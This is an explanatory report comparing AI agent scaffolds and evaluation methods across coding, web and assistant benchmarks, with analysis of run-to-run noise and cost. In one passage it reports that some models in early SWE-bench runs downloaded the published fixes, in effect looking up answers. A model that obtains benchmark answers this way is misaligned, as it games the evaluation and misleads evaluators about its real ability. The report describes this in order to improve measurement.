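The choice of search method mattered less than how a mathematician set up the problem. AlphaEvolve had improved one bound, where lower is better, from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that a program could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482 for $20. The new formulation improved the bound about twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

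But results at $20 don't show how well a method would do with far more money. One of the nine problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. Both baselines found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402, while AlphaEvolve had found 593 with an unknown and probably much larger budget. Some of that gap may also come from expert knowledge in AlphaEvolve's prompts.

The third domain was Kaggle machine learning competitions, with 24 hours and one graphics card for each attempt. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for these competitions, in six out of ten, and both reached medal level in five. Random sampling did much worse, matching the median human competitor in only four competitions, while the other two methods each did so in eight. Programs for these competitions almost never ran on the first try, so the researchers had to add a debugging step to both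 sampling baselines. Some structure was therefore necessary, though much less than AIDE has.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Optimize Algorithms Autonomously?*, went further and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to keep improving its own solution. It slightly beat the published record for the 26 circles, but the run took 16.6 hours and its budget wasn't matched to another method's. The result suggests that a general agent can do without a special evolution framework. It doesn't suggest that a simple scaffold is enough, because Claude Code is itself a large product.

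### When the search picks a lucky scaffold

The second domain Gideoni and colleagues studied is the closest to agent design, because the programs being evolved were themselves scaffolds. Each one could call a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times to answer a question from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The search methods tried dozens of scaffolds on the 2024 questions and picked the best, which the researchers then tested on the 2025 questions. They compared the chosen scaffolds with a hand-written one that asks the model the same question ten times and takes the most common answer.

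The hand-written vote beat the evolved scaffolds. Between the 2024 and 2025 questions, the evolved scaffolds lost more than ten points of accuracy, while the vote lost about five. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would affect every scaffold. The evolved scaffolds' additional drop came from how the search had selected them.

AIME has only 30 questions a year. To save money, the search scored each scaffold on three passes through them, or 90 answers. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that getting the standard deviation of a score down to half a point takes more than 60 passes. The standard deviation normally shrinks with the square root of the number of passes, so with three it would be at least 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds were all equally good, the highest scorer would then beat its true average by about five points through chance. This is roughly the size of the extra drop in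 the evolved scaffolds' scores.

Using ten passes instead of three confirmed that the original scores had been too high. It also removed any clear difference between ShinkaEvolve and random sampling, as a ShinkaEvolve run had a 49 percent chance of beating a random sampling run. Gideoni and colleagues then tried a short first round for all scaffolds and a longer second round for the promising ones. With this method, random sampling found a scaffold about as good as the ten-answer vote, but no better. Automated search can still be useful to an evaluator, provided that enough of the budget goes to checking its winners.

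### Debate against a vote

It is easy to make the same mistake with multi-agent systems, because five agents that discuss a question for two rounds make ten calls. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reanalysed experiments by Choi and colleagues on 14 model-benchmark pairs. On average, a single run scored 67.0 percent and a debate among five agents scored 71.5 percent, but a majority vote over five independent answers scored 74.7 percent.

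The vote used fewer resources than the debate, because the five answers were the ones the agents gave before they started to discuss. The difference in tokens can be large. Let K be the number of agents, T the number of rounds, and r the share of an ordinary call's tokens that the answer takes up. If each agent reads its peers' latest messages in every later round, the debate costs as much as this many independent answers:

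KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this comes to 20 answers. Such a debate should be compared with a vote over 20 answers, but it did worse than a vote over just five.

*PACE* concludes from this that showing communication helps requires a baseline that uses at least as many resources as the agents, while a baseline that uses no more than the agents is enough to show that it doesn't help. Across nine published studies, a multi-agent system beat a single pass in 123 comparisons. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared against a baseline with repeated sampling. The lead held in the other 70, although in some of those it might not hold against a larger baseline.

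There is a theoretical reason to expect a simple agent to do as well as a team on the same budget when all the agents have the same information. The team's messages can't add any information about the answer beyond what is in the prompt, so discussion is just one way to spend more computation. It may still be useful, and only experiments can show whether it beats voting. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested three model families on questions that require several facts. With equal budgets for reasoning tokens, single agents consistently matched or beat the teams. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with three roles improved by 11.2 points and a single agent by 9.7, a difference that chance could easily explain. The team still only tied the single agent when it had two to three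 times the compute.

Agents that each hold different evidence could in principle gain more from talking to each other. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this, a debate beat a group of independent answers that used less compute, but it scored below random guessing among the four options. The experiment used only one open-weight model, so we can infer little from it about what stronger models could do with divided evidence.

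### Does cost matter if only the maximum does?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluations should control for cost even when the goal is to measure the most a model can do and the evaluator may not care that one agent costs fifty times as much as another. Their reason is that accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent scored higher because of a better design or because it retried more.

The distinction also affects the estimate of the maximum. Suppose an elaborate agent makes ten calls and solves 75 percent of tasks, while a single call solves 60 percent. An evaluator who stops there will report 75 percent as the maximum. If ten plain attempts, with a way of choosing between them, would have solved 80 percent, that estimate is at least five points too low, and the money would have been better spent on the plain attempts. If the ten attempts would have solved only 70 percent, the elaborate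 agent's structure adds something beyond the extra calls. The evaluator should then keep it and test several attempts with the elaborate agent.

Scaffolds that perform equally well at one budget may not at another. Agentless stopped improving because of its voting rule, and a scaffold with a better way of choosing among candidate solutions might have kept improving. An evaluator who wants to know the best achievable performance therefore needs to compare scaffolds at several budgets, up to the largest anyone would plausibly spend.

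The method for choosing among attempts also has to be part of the system. If the evaluator uses the benchmark's hidden tests to pick the successful attempt, the score measures what the model could do with a perfect checker. With such a checker, Agentless would have solved 30 more tasks.

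## Does a hundred-line agent match full coding products?

Agentless was simple because a program fixed the order of the steps, whereas mini-SWE-agent, which appeared in July 2025, is simple because it gives the model a single tool and leaves almost every decision to it. The Princeton and Stanford researchers behind SWE-bench and SWE-agent wrote it after concluding that newer models no longer needed most of SWE-agent's special commands. Its project page, SWE-agent's *Nano SWE Agent*, lists 100 lines of Python for the agent and about 100 more for the environment, the model connection and the script that starts a run.

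### How mini-SWE-agent works

mini-SWE-agent is the plain agent loop with almost nothing added. On the Django username bug, the model might begin with `grep -rn "UsernameValidator" .` to search the project. The program runs that command in a fresh shell, adds the command and its output to the end of the conversation, and asks the model for the next one. The run ends when the model issues a command that prints an agreed closing line, or when it reaches a limit such as a maximum number of steps.

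The agent's only tool is the bash shell. Gulati (2025) points out in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* that the program didn't use the function-calling interface that model providers offer. It searched the text of each reply for a command, so it worked with any model that could write one. Version 2 switched to function calling, and the SWE-bench maintainers warn that scores from the two versions may not be comparable.

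Each command runs in its own shell. If the model moves to another folder, the next command still starts in the original one, although changes to files remain. The model therefore has to combine steps that depend on each other into one command. Separate shells also mean that a command that breaks its shell can't affect the next one, and that a developer can move the agent into an isolated container by changing one function call.

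The history only grows. The program never summarises or deletes earlier messages, so a long enough run overflows the context window and stops.

### From 65 to 97 percent

The SWE-bench team announced in July 2025 that mini-SWE-agent had solved 65 percent of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had reported about 70 percent for the same model with its own scaffold, a difference of about 25 tasks. Mini-SWE-agent's simplicity may not explain the difference, because Anthropic never published the scaffold it used. Anthropic had deliberately kept its scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet minimal and may have done the same for Sonnet 4.

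A better comparison is with SWE-agent, the same developers' earlier agent. It scored 33.6 percent in 2024, apparently with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and mini-SWE-agent scored nearly twice that with a newer model and far less code. Earlier models gained more from richer scaffolds, so SWE-agent's special commands may well have been worth including at the time.

Scores then rose with each generation of models. One of the developers, posting as klieret (2025), reported 70.6 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Runs with Sonnet 4.5 cost more than runs with Sonnet 4, despite the same price per token, because it took more steps. The SWE-agent team later listed 74 percent with Gemini 3 Pro. As of September 1, 2026, Vals AI's SWE-bench table has Claude Opus 5 at 97.0 percent, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2. The SWE-bench maintainers say they don't tune mini-SWE-agent for higher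 scores, so most of the rise probably comes from the models, including any fixes they memorised.

The table from Vals AI also has two models that ran in mini-SWE-agent and in at least one commercial product:

| Model | Scaffold | Pass rate | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
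| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |

mini-SWE-agent scored higher in all three comparisons, by 14 tasks in the one with Claude Opus 4.8 and by 31 and 32 in the two with GPT-5.5. But it took about four times as long as Claude Code and Codex and cost at least twice as much. Those two products may have run the model at a lower reasoning setting, which would explain part of the gap. Factory took about as long as mini-SWE-agent and cost only a little less, so a difference in budget explains less of Factory's lower score.

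### How much does a score move by itself?

Vals AI lists one score per configuration. To judge whether a gap of three or six points is meaningful, we also need to know how much scores vary between runs of the same scaffold.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), cited in Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), reports the results of running unchanged configurations ten times each on Verified. Each configuration's ten scores spread over 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the temperature at zero.

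If a single run's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Two equally good scaffolds would then differ by more than four points about one time in twenty. The 2.8-point gap for Claude Opus 4.8 could easily be due to chance. The gaps for GPT-5.5 probably aren't, but we can't learn much about the scaffolds from them without knowing the settings of each run.

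### Seven models in three scaffolds

Liu and Han ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code and the open-source coding product OpenCode. They repeated many of the runs unchanged, so that they could compare the differences between scaffolds with the variation between identical runs. The models ranged from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Liu and Han ran on their own servers, to Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Code and OpenCode both have separate tools for reading and editing files, lengthy built-in instructions, and a feature that automatically summarises the history. Before any work begins, the instructions and tool descriptions take up about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code.

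The evaluation excluded eight tasks from Verified because their tests needed a public website. All seven models tried the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators had expected to take more than an hour. Four models also tried the other 447, of which 445 gave usable scores.

Liu and Han also cut off internet access because, in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. The models passed 96 percent of the time when they downloaded the fix, compared with 71 percent when they never used the network. A comparison that allows such downloads may partly measure how easily each scaffold lets the model look up the answer.

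These are the numbers of hard tasks solved in each run, out of 45 except where noted:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 14 (of 44) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
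| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

Each scaffold did best on two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, Claude Code scored 0.4 points higher than mini-SWE-agent and 1.5 points higher than OpenCode, but both differences could be due to chance.

The larger set gives a tighter estimate. Across its four models, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The interval covers the true differences that fit the data reasonably well, so an average lead of two points for either scaffold is unlikely.

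Results for individual models differed from the average. mini-SWE-agent was 1.8 and 1.4 points ahead with the two Qwen models, while Claude Code was 1.6 ahead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 2.0 ahead with Claude Opus 5.5. On the hard tasks, Claude Code was 5.6 points ahead with Qwen3.8-27B and slightly behind with Opus 5.5, which doesn't support the idea that stronger models benefit more from Claude Code. For any single model, the data rule out only a gap of more than five points between the two scaffolds.

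Opus 5.5 is the fairest test of Claude Code because Anthropic makes both. Claude Code has to reach other companies' models through a compatibility layer, which could worsen its results. Even with Opus 5.5, it had no lead on the hard tasks. On the 391 easier tasks that all three scaffolds completed, it solved 95.1 percent, compared with 93.1 percent for mini-SWE-agent and 93.4 percent for OpenCode.

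But all three solved the same 358 of those tasks and failed the same 15, so their results differed on only 18. Many of the 358 may be too easy for this model, or it may have memorized the fixes in training, which cutting off the internet can't prevent.

Another experiment had a similar result. In three normal runs on the 45 hardest bugs, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 fixed 36, 35 and 35. Without its file-editing tools, it fixed 36 and 37 in two runs. Without a shell, and so unable to run any code, it fixed 34. A release from a year earlier also fixed 34, at less than half the cost. Since the model could fix 34 of these bugs without running a test, the tasks probably don't require much from the scaffold.

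The tie also holds outside SWE-bench. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each scaffold on 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks, and the results rule out a gap of more than two points between any two scaffolds. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code ranked first in the first run and last in the second.

### Swapping the scaffold or running it again

Two scaffolds could have the same pass rate and still solve different tasks, so Liu and Han counted how many outcomes switched between pass and fail from one run to another. On the hard tasks, a median of 13 percent switched on a rerun, and the median was also 13 percent when the scaffold changed. When the model changed but the scaffold stayed the same, 26 percent switched.

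The scaffold also made little difference to which files the model edited. On a scale where 1 means two attempts edited identical sets of files, attempts by the same configuration scored 0.80, attempts in different scaffolds 0.79, and attempts by different models 0.74.

There was also no sign that any scaffold could reliably solve particular tasks that others couldn't. With the two Qwen models, Liu and Han found 12 cases in which only one of a pair of scaffolds solved a task in the first round and only one solved it in the second. It was the same scaffold both times in five cases and a different one in seven, which is about what coin tosses would produce, though 12 cases aren't many.

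The share of changed outcomes also tells us how noisy a pass rate is. Suppose a configuration solves a given task with probability p. Two runs disagree on that task with probability 2p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the difference between the two outcomes. If the share of changed outcomes over n tasks is f, and attempts are independent, the difference between the two pass rates has a standard deviation of:

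√(f / n)

With f = 0.13, this is 5.4 points on 45 tasks and 1.7 points on 445. Two equally good scaffolds could therefore differ by ten points on the hard tasks by chance.

A small set of tasks can also hide a real difference. To compare two runs, Liu and Han's test uses only the tasks that one run solved and the other failed, usually about six of the 45. If there are five such tasks and the same scaffold solved them all, the result still misses the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, because two equally good scaffolds would produce a split that lopsided 6.25 percent of the time. Liu and Han calculate that a true gap of 13 points on 45 tasks would be detected only about half the time, and that no gap of any size would be detected four times in five. With 445 tasks and a single run per scaffold, the test has a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of about five points. Zhipu AI, which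 develops ZCode, advertises a lead over Claude Code of only 2.4 points.

A statistically significant result from a single run can also mislead. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant gap. With both runs combined, the gap shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

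### When the scaffold did matter

The clearest scaffold effect was OpenCode's lower score with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. OpenCode solved 70.1 percent of the tasks, while Claude Code solved 78.2 percent and mini-SWE-agent 79.3 percent. The gap of eight to nine points is too large to be normal variation between reruns.

Part of the cause seems to be a limit on the length of a single response. OpenCode cut off any response at 32,000 tokens, sometimes while the model was still reasoning, and didn't ask it to continue. This ended 34 of its attempts, and 33 of those failed. In 32 of them the model hadn't changed any files. Claude Code's limit cut off responses in 52 attempts, but Claude Code nearly always prompted the model to continue, and only one of those attempts ended because of the cutoff. mini-SWE-agent never reached the limit, as its longest response was 13,000 tokens.

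Liu and Han excluded every task on which either scaffold hit a limit or lost its attempt to a technical fault. OpenCode's deficit then fell to 3.4 points against Claude Code and 4.6 against mini-SWE-agent, which suggests that cut-off responses account for about half of the original gap.

Attempts to fix the problem gave weaker evidence. Raising the limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, but the increase was not statistically significant. Liu and Han also added Claude Code's prompt to continue and reran 41 tasks that had failed in this way. The success rate rose from 58.5 to 63.4 percent, but the model seldom hit the limit the second time, so the prompt was rarely used. Giving OpenCode more time didn't help.

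OpenCode had the largest lead in the study when running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. It solved 27 tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a gap of 14 points with a 90 percent interval from 7 to 23. On the larger set, the lead was less than two points. The true gap on the hard tasks is probably smaller than 14 points, because this was the largest of 21 differences measured on them. Still, OpenCode's results varied between models by more than chance would predict, so the best scaffold seems to depend somewhat on the model.

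mini-SWE-agent's lack of memory management turned out to matter less than one might expect. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of the 45 hard attempts overflowed the context window, while the other two scaffolds lost at most one attempt this way. But the other scaffolds solved only three of those 11 tasks, so the model would probably have failed most of them anyway. Even if it had solved all three, mini-SWE-agent would have gained 6.7 points on the hard tasks. The same calculation gives 1.3 points on the larger set.

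Turning off the reasoning a model does before it answers did more harm. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the hard tasks, this lowered mini-SWE-agent's pass rate by 11 points, while Claude Code and OpenCode gained two or three points, which could be chance. Perhaps the products' longer instructions make up for some of the missing reasoning. But HY4-Preview also lost 11 points in Claude Code when Liu and Han turned off its reasoning, so any such benefit doesn't extend to every model.

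### The lightest scaffold can cost the most

Liu and Han's full title is *What Does a Harness Buy? Tokens, Mostly*, but the scaffold that sends the least text at each step isn't always the cheapest. These are the average costs of an attempt at a hard task, from the first run of each configuration:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.81 yuan | 0.97 yuan | 0.56 yuan |
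| HY4-Preview | 2.86 yuan | 4.13 yuan | 2.41 yuan |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.98 yuan | 1.02 yuan | 0.66 yuan |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 |

Three quantities determine most of the cost: the text that the scaffold sends at every step (P tokens), the amount that each step adds to the history (g tokens), and the number of steps (n). If nothing shortens the history, the total input is about:

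nP + g × n(n − 1) / 2

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps and added about 1,040 tokens per step, while Claude Code took 104 steps and added about 1,310. The formula gives roughly 10.3 million tokens for mini-SWE-agent and 8.7 million for Claude Code. Claude Code starts every step with 20 times as much standing text, but mini-SWE-agent's extra steps outweigh its shorter prompt.

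With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code and OpenCode took about the same number of steps, but Claude Code cost more because its prompt and history were longer. Over two runs, the cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode 36, a difference that could be due to chance.

The scaffolds' scores could differ under a tight token budget. Liu and Han took the finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set and counted as failures any that had produced more than about 7,900 tokens of output. All three scaffolds had scored about 83 percent without the limit, but with it Claude Code's pass rate was 53.5 percent, OpenCode's 49.2 and mini-SWE-agent's 33.7. The drop was largest for mini-SWE-agent because it wrote more per task. An agent that knew about the limit might have worked differently, so this shows only that equal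 scores at a generous budget don't imply equal scores at a small one.

### Why other studies find different gaps

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) also kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold. It tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks, with one run of each model in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. None of the three scaffolds is minimal, so the study doesn't test whether a hundred-line agent is enough.

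OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK tied with both models, at 50 percent with one and 46 percent with the other. Goose was two points behind with Qwen and eight behind with MiniMax. The 95 percent interval for the eight-point gap runs from 18 points behind to level. If three equally good scaffolds each ran once on 50 tasks, and 13 percent of outcomes changed between reruns, the best would beat the worst by about six points on average. Chance alone would therefore produce gaps about as large as the ones Vats and Golev found.

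Vats and Golev also report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. This is hard to believe, because Goose's total with Qwen comes to about 750 tokens per turn, although a scaffold normally sends its instructions and the whole conversation at every turn. OpenCode's total comes to about 26,000 per turn. Vats and Golev used a single total reported by Goose, but added up input, output and cached tokens for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. They consider the ratio robust because it compares totals, but Goose's total may well leave out most of the repeated input. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK is more reliable because their tokens were counted the same way. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens as OpenHands-SDK with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax.

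Other studies have found much larger gaps in pass rate. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) by Zheng, Han and colleagues, which Liu and Han cite, the best and worst of five scaffolds using the same model differed by 27.4 points, far more than reruns normally vary.

A likely explanation is the adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to a benchmark, for example by passing on the task and collecting the finished patch. If the adapter fails to collect a patch, the benchmark counts a failure even if the model fixed the bug. In the same study, one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 percent with a full one. That difference of 54 points is twice the whole spread between scaffolds. A low score may therefore reflect only a poor adapter.

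The size of the gap also depends on which scaffolds and tasks are compared. Liu and Han compared three mature programs that already worked well with SWE-bench, on tasks that recent models mostly solve, which leaves little room for a gap. The gap can be larger with harder tasks or a scaffold built for some other purpose. Comparing more scaffolds also widens the expected spread between the best and worst scores, even if all the scaffolds are equally good. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), another benchmark that Liu and Han cite, the scores of five scaffolds with the same model spanned 4.9 points, while those of twelve models in the same scaffold spanned 16.8.

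### Match, beat, or cannot be told apart?

The evidence is too weak to say that a hundred-line agent beats full coding products. The best evidence is that GPT-5.5 scored six points higher in mini-SWE-agent than in Codex and Factory, but Vals AI did not report any reruns or matching settings for that comparison. Liu and Han found no consistent advantage for mini-SWE-agent over Claude Code.

It is fair to say that the hundred-line agent matches full coding products on the larger set, averaged over the four models, because the interval excludes a gap of two points in either direction. This applies to short bug fixes with a generous budget, and the two could still perform differently on longer jobs.

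For a single model, it is more accurate to say that the scaffolds cannot be told apart than that they match. Most of these experiments would miss a true difference of three points, which is 15 tasks on Verified and enough to change the order of a leaderboard. The tie also doesn't show whether Claude Code's extra components all have no effect or whether some help and others hurt.

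## Do simpler scaffolds also hold up on web, terminal and assistant tasks?

Small scaffolds are unusually well suited to fixing bugs in existing projects, because the model can do everything through a shell, was trained on a lot of similar code, and can run a program to check its work. An agent that has to research a question online or work through a hospital's insurance portal lacks some of these advantages. On such tasks, the results are more mixed than on SWE-bench, and the gaps between scaffolds are often much larger.

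### A general-purpose agent against specialised ones

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They used nine models and made 21,730 attempts, at a cost of about $40,000. For most benchmarks they used an existing scaffold written for that kind of task. They also wrote a generalist scaffold, with the same general-purpose tools and prompts for every task, and ran it on three of the benchmarks.

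The specialised scaffolds usually beat the generalist. SWE-agent won 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random sample of 50 tasks from Verified. CORE-Agent won 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to reproduce the results of research papers. If two scaffolds were equally good and the comparisons independent, a split of 9 to 3 or wider would still occur about 15 percent of the time, so the CORE-Bench result is only suggestive. A split of 11 to 1 would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

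Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, picked out the largest gaps on the coding tasks. HAL's results page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, gives the scores and the cost of all 50 tasks:

| Model | SWE-agent | HAL generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% ($506) | 34% ($128) |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 46% ($163) | 12% ($58) |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 54% ($259) | 6% ($87) |

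Nearly all the scores on that page come from a single run on 50 tasks, which is a small sample. In one of the few cases with two runs, the same configuration of Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54 percent in one and 68 percent in the other. Gaps of 34 points or more are too large to be explained by this kind of variation.

These results don't show that an elaborate scaffold beats a simple one, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.6 percent on the full Verified set in mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a shell. Random selection of the 50 tasks in the sample could shift a score by six or seven points, but not by 36. General-purpose tools were therefore enough for this model, and something else about the generalist must have lowered its score.

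Some of the lowest scores look like the result of faults. GPT-4.1 has one entry at 44 percent and another at 2. o3 solved 23 bugs, or 46 percent, in one scaffold and none in another, an entry for which the researchers paid $586. Gaps this large probably come from an incompatibility between the model and the scaffold, much like the bad adapter that lowered one scaffold's score by 54 points in *Claw-SWE-Bench*.

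A scaffold can be minimal or elaborate whether it is general or specialised for one kind of task. mini-SWE-agent is minimal and has completely general tools. CORE-Agent is specialised at least partly by prompts that direct the model towards reproducing papers, which add little complexity. HAL's comparison supports fitting the scaffold to the task, but it doesn't show whether adding components helps.

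A specialised scaffold can also make benchmark results invalid. HAL was supposed to include a third comparison, on an airline customer-service benchmark called TAU-bench. The specialised scaffold gave the model worked examples, some of which were actual benchmark tasks. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this in the logs after they had paid for the runs, and discarded the results.

HAL compared two specialised scaffolds on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, such as applying filters in an online shop. Browser-Use controls the browser through an automation library, while SeeAct works from screenshots. Claude models did better in Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 to run and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, yet their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Neither scaffold is minimal, so we still don't know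 how a bare loop would do on these tasks.

### A plain loop against planners on GAIA

GAIA is a benchmark of 466 questions for a general assistant, which can require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on its two easier levels, with 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 at Level 2. Each configuration had three attempts at every question. Starace registered the hypotheses and the design before collecting any data, and compared these scaffolds:

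- ReAct, the plain agent loop, which had a shell, a Python interpreter and a web browser.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, a multi-agent design. A planner splits up the task, an actor carries out the parts with tools, and a rater reviews progress and decides whether to revise or finish.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model first writes a plan without using any tools. A fresh prompt then gives it the plan to carry out.

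The table shows the percentage-point gap between the best and worst scaffolds for each model, and the multi-agent scaffold's lead over the plain loop at Level 2.

| Model | Best minus worst, Level 1 | Best minus worst, Level 2 | Planner-Actor-Rater minus ReAct, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 19.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 27.9 |
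| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 1.6 |

On the easier questions, the plain loop did about as well as any other scaffold for the three strongest models. On the harder ones, it fell well behind with all three Anthropic models; Opus, for example, scored 56 percent in ReAct and 84 percent in the multi-agent scaffold.

Opus's 28-point gap may be overstated. Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software couldn't read, which ended many attempts in the two planning scaffolds. The table excludes those attempts. If they would all have failed, the gap shrinks to 14 points. It is 28 only if they would have succeeded as often as the others.

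The difference in tools is a bigger problem for the comparison. Starace had planned to give all three scaffolds the same tools, but ReAct kept the browser it came with, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. The gap therefore reflects both planning and tools. At Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6.4 for planner-then-executor. Clicking through web pages takes more calls than reading search results, so ReAct might have done much better with the search tool.

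The two planning scaffolds shared the same tools, and neither was consistently better. Gemini scored 86.0 percent at Level 2 with the simpler one, planner-then-executor, and 75.2 percent with the three-role design. Planner-then-executor was also the cheapest option for Gemini, at 23 cents per correct answer. But Haiku scored only 22.6 percent with it at Level 1, about half its score with its best scaffold. A weak model may do badly because it follows its own poor plan.

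This study is less discouraging for multi-agent systems than the debates in which five agents lost to a simple vote. Planner-Actor-Rater made fewer tool calls and wrote less than ReAct, so its lead with the Anthropic models didn't come from more output. At Level 2, it also recovered in 57 percent of attempts with a failed tool call, compared with 38 percent for ReAct. Planner-then-executor recovered in 51 percent without a rater, so having a rater notice the failure may explain only part of the difference.

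Starace expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffold. Among the Anthropic models, this was true at Level 1 but false at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of all. Developers therefore can't assume that the scaffold will stop mattering as models improve. But all five models ran with extended reasoning turned off. With it on, a model may do much of the planning itself, so the plain loop's deficit could be smaller under normal settings.

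### Everyday assistant tasks

The best result for simple scaffolds outside coding comes from Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForge RL*. They trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, first on successful runs by a stronger model and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for attempts that succeed. They tested it on ClawEval, a benchmark of everyday jobs such as reading email or updating a helpdesk ticket. The four scaffolds appear here in order of sophistication, from the plainest to the most elaborate:

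| Scaffold | Pass rate before training | Pass rate after training | At least one success in three attempts, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | 26.1% | 45.1% | 55.9% |
| ZeroClaw | 32.5% | 48.5% | 67.1% |
| OpenClaw | 11.4% | 20.9% | 27.8% |
| Codex | 12.2% | 32.5% | 51.5% |

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant, and ZeroClaw is a lightweight version of it. The two simpler scaffolds scored highest both before and after training. After training, though, the more sophisticated scaffold in each pair outscored the simpler one, so scores don't fall steadily as scaffolds get more elaborate.

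The simple scaffolds also suited ClawEval better, for reasons that have little to do with simplicity. ReAct and ZeroClaw can offer ClawEval's own tools to the model directly. OpenClaw and Codex don't easily accept custom tools, so Yu and colleagues had to describe each one in a separate instruction file. ReAct is also ClawEval's default scaffold. As in HAL, the scaffolds that suited the benchmark did better, but this time they were the simple ones.

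Codex did worse partly because the model was unfamiliar with it. Training the model only in ZeroClaw raised its pass rate in Codex by 4.6 points, while training it in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex together raised it by 20.3. The last column of the table suggests that the model was also less consistent in Codex. Codex trailed the ReAct loop by 12.6 points on a single attempt but by only 4.4 with three attempts, so the model could solve almost as many tasks in Codex.

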